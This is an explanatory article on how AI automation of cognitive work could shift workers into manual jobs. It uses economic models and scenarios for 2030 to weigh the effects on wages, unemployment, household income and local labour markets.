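As AI takes over intelligence tasks, workers move into physical ones. In the main version, with physical capital and the total number of workers fixed, the wage is proportional to

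(*Y* / *β*)^(1/0.6),

where *Y* is the economy's output and *β* is the share of workers in the physical sector. If automation raises output by 2% while *β* rises by 4%, from 30% to 31.2%, the wage falls by about 3%. If output rises by 6% instead, the wage rises by about 3%.

In the baseline simulation, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. Higher output raises wages, while workers crowding into physical jobs lowers them, and the second effect eventually becomes larger. When Kording and Marinescu instead let the stock of AI double every six months, wages rise and then level off without falling, because once AI has taken over all intelligence work, adding more AI raises pay for physical work by less and less.

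Workers in this model move freely between the sectors, so everyone earns the same wage. An accountant can immediately become a roofer at a roofer's pay. In reality, accountants would fare worse than the model predicts, and roofers would probably fare better because they would face much less competition.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic, models two groups of workers whose pay can differ. The first group works in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62% of American workers. The second works in all other occupations, such as construction and cleaning. In the model, AI directly affects only the first group.

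The table shows their results for the start of 2030. GDP and pay are relative to the same economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of today's cognitive work that AI performs | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
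| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Manual workers gain in all three scenarios, unlike in the two-sector example. AI doesn't do their tasks, so employers need more of them as output grows. In the model, demand for these workers rises by 1% for each 1% rise in output and falls by about 0.5% for each 1% rise in their pay. If output grows by 8% but the number of manual workers grows by only 5%, their pay has to rise by about 6% for demand to match supply.

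Few workers arrive because changing occupation is hard. In American data from 2010 to 2019, 19% of unemployed people from cognitive occupations who found work took a job in the other group, and 11% moved the opposite way. From these figures Korinek and colleagues calculate that searching for a job in the other group is only 0.17 times as effective as searching in one's own:

√((19/81) × (11/89)) ≈ 0.17.

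They assume this falls to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one, because crossing gets harder when many people try it at once. The public is also pessimistic. In a survey of 10,980 American adults, the typical answer implied that a worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search.

The 11% also shows that the barrier in the two-sector example is too strict, since some manual workers do move into cognitive jobs. But such jobs are less likely to be available after AI has reduced demand for cognitive workers.

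Whether cognitive workers lose mainly through lower pay or through unemployment depends on how quickly their pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between actual pay and the level that would clear the market closes each year. If pay in the extreme scenario adjusted at once, it would end up 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If it adjusted very slowly, those who kept their jobs would earn 3% more than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Measuring only pay or only unemployment can therefore miss much of the loss.

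Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as without AI, because workers get a smaller share of a larger economy. Nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less, and Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up their loss. The economy could afford it, but they note that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent.

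The scenarios aren't forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues give them no probabilities. McCrory, a co-author, told Axios that they "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers. A manager who becomes an electrician in the model immediately earns an electrician's average pay, whereas a real manager would start as an apprentice. The 33.6% rise therefore describes people already in the trades much better than it does newcomers.

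### Could manual workers gain from cheaper office work?

If the scenarios are right, automating language tasks before physical ones helps manual workers until robots arrive. Anthropic gives construction as an example. If AI speeds up design and permitting, builders can start more projects, and the extra demand for construction workers raises their pay.

The size of this effect depends on what limits construction. If design and permits make up a tenth of the cost of a house and AI halves that part, the house becomes 5% cheaper. Even if buyers then want 10% more houses, that is far less than the 50% rise in the manual wage bill needed to keep everyone's pay at 1 in the two-sector example. The effect could be much larger in a city where slow permits are the main limit on building, and close to zero where the limit is a shortage of land.

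Wages also depend on the supply of capital. More building requires machinery and finance, and data centres compete for some of the same money. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as land to their slowest simulation, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising indefinitely.

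Lower spending by office workers could cancel part of the gain, because people who lose a salary put off haircuts, restaurant meals and new kitchens. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits this effect. The drop in spending would probably affect waiters and hairdressers more than electricians who work on data centres.

The case that workers will gain seems fairly strong for skilled trades that AI-related investment directly requires and that take years to enter. It is weaker for jobs such as cleaning and packing, which displaced office workers could start almost immediately.

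### Who can change jobs?

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, which cover 96% of the US workforce, by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The think tank Brookings lists the components of the score:

- **savings**, which let people search for longer or pay for training
- **age**, since older workers have fewer years in which to recover the cost of retraining
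- **local job density**, because a place with many employers offers more openings
- **transferable skills**, which make a person useful in other occupations

Most US workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are relatively well placed to adapt to losing their jobs. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter with the highest AI exposure are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million workers, mainly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. About 86% of them, or 5.2 million, are women.

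These scores are averages for whole occupations, so a software developer with large debts is rated more adaptable than a secretary with a paid-off house. They also describe how well someone could cope with losing a job in an ordinary labour market. Savings that cover a four-month job search help much less if thousands of similar workers apply for the same openings and the search takes a year.

People who can cope with job loss are also not necessarily willing to do manual work. In the data that Korinek and colleagues used, 28% of unemployed sales and office workers who found a job left cognitive work, compared with 10% of managers and professionals. The clerical workers who are worst placed to adapt belong to a broad group that leaves cognitive work relatively often, though many may do so because they can't afford to wait. Managers and professionals have mostly found other cognitive jobs.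 That has served them well so far, but it would work less well if AI reduced demand for many kinds of cognitive work at once.

Displaced clerical workers who move into manual work also enter different jobs. A 55-year-old secretary is more likely to become a care assistant or a shop cleaner than a roofer, because care and cleaning jobs are easier to start and less hard on the body. If displaced clerical workers mainly enter these jobs, the workers already there, many of whom are also women on low pay, will face more of the competition. Average pay for manual work could then rise while pay for care and cleaning falls, which a model with only two groups of occupations can't show.

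### Households and towns that depend on both

A couple with one office worker and one manual worker is partly insured against the order of automation. In the two-sector example, they earn 1.5 whether language models or robots come first, whereas two manual workers earn 1.5 if language models come first and 1 if robots do.

The insurance is weaker when the office worker loses their job. If both partners in a mixed couple with equal pay keep their jobs in the extreme scenario, their joint income is 11% higher than it would have been without AI. If the office worker is unemployed, it is 33% lower, before any benefits. The joint income of two office workers would be 56% lower if one lost their job, so the mixed couple is still much safer.

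A town with both kinds of work is less protected than a couple with both, because the town's jobs depend on one another. If an insurance company closes its local office, nearby cafés, cleaners and builders lose customers too, as shops and builders did where factories installed robots. Higher demand for builders elsewhere in the country doesn't help builders in a town where nobody is building, unless they can afford to move.

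Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of Manning and Aguirre's work reports that workers with high exposure and little capacity to adapt are more concentrated in smaller metropolitan areas and college towns, with high shares in the Mountain West and parts of the Midwest. These places often have few other employers. New York has more office jobs at risk, but a displaced clerk there can apply to hundreds of firms without moving.

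In a town with an insurance office and a large warehouse, the effect on workers depends heavily on the time between the two waves of automation. If the warehouse automates 20 years after the office, it can employ some displaced clerks until many of them retire. If the gap is only two years, clerks and packers look for work at the same time.

### If robots follow too soon

Moving into manual work helps displaced workers only if the work lasts long enough to repay the cost of entering it. Suppose a laid-off office worker could earn 0.6 a year in another office job, or 0.8 a year in a trade after two years of unpaid training. She would lose 1.2 in wages while training and then earn an extra 0.2 a year, so she would need six years in the trade to break even. If robots take over the trade four years after she qualifies, she would have been better off taking the office job.

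Korinek and Suh thought in 2024 that robotics could affect non-routine manual jobs in the same wave as office jobs. The other models are of little use for studying this case. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030, and Kording and Marinescu hold physical capital fixed in their baseline.

Higher manual pay would encourage firms to buy robots. A 33.6% rise in wages lowers the cost of a robot relative to a worker by about as much as a 25% fall in the robot's cost. But robots still cost far more than people for most of the work they can do, so higher wages alone probably wouldn't lead firms to automate most manual work. A large fall in the cost of installing and supervising robots would be a much greater threat to manual jobs.

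Packing and driving need relatively little training, so a displaced office worker can start soon, but these are among the first physical jobs that robots are likely to take over. Nursing and electrical work should last longer, but they take years to learn and usually require a licence. A 20-year-old can spend those years training and still have four decades of work ahead, but a 58-year-old clerk with few savings is more likely to take a packing job and may then lose work to a machine a second time.
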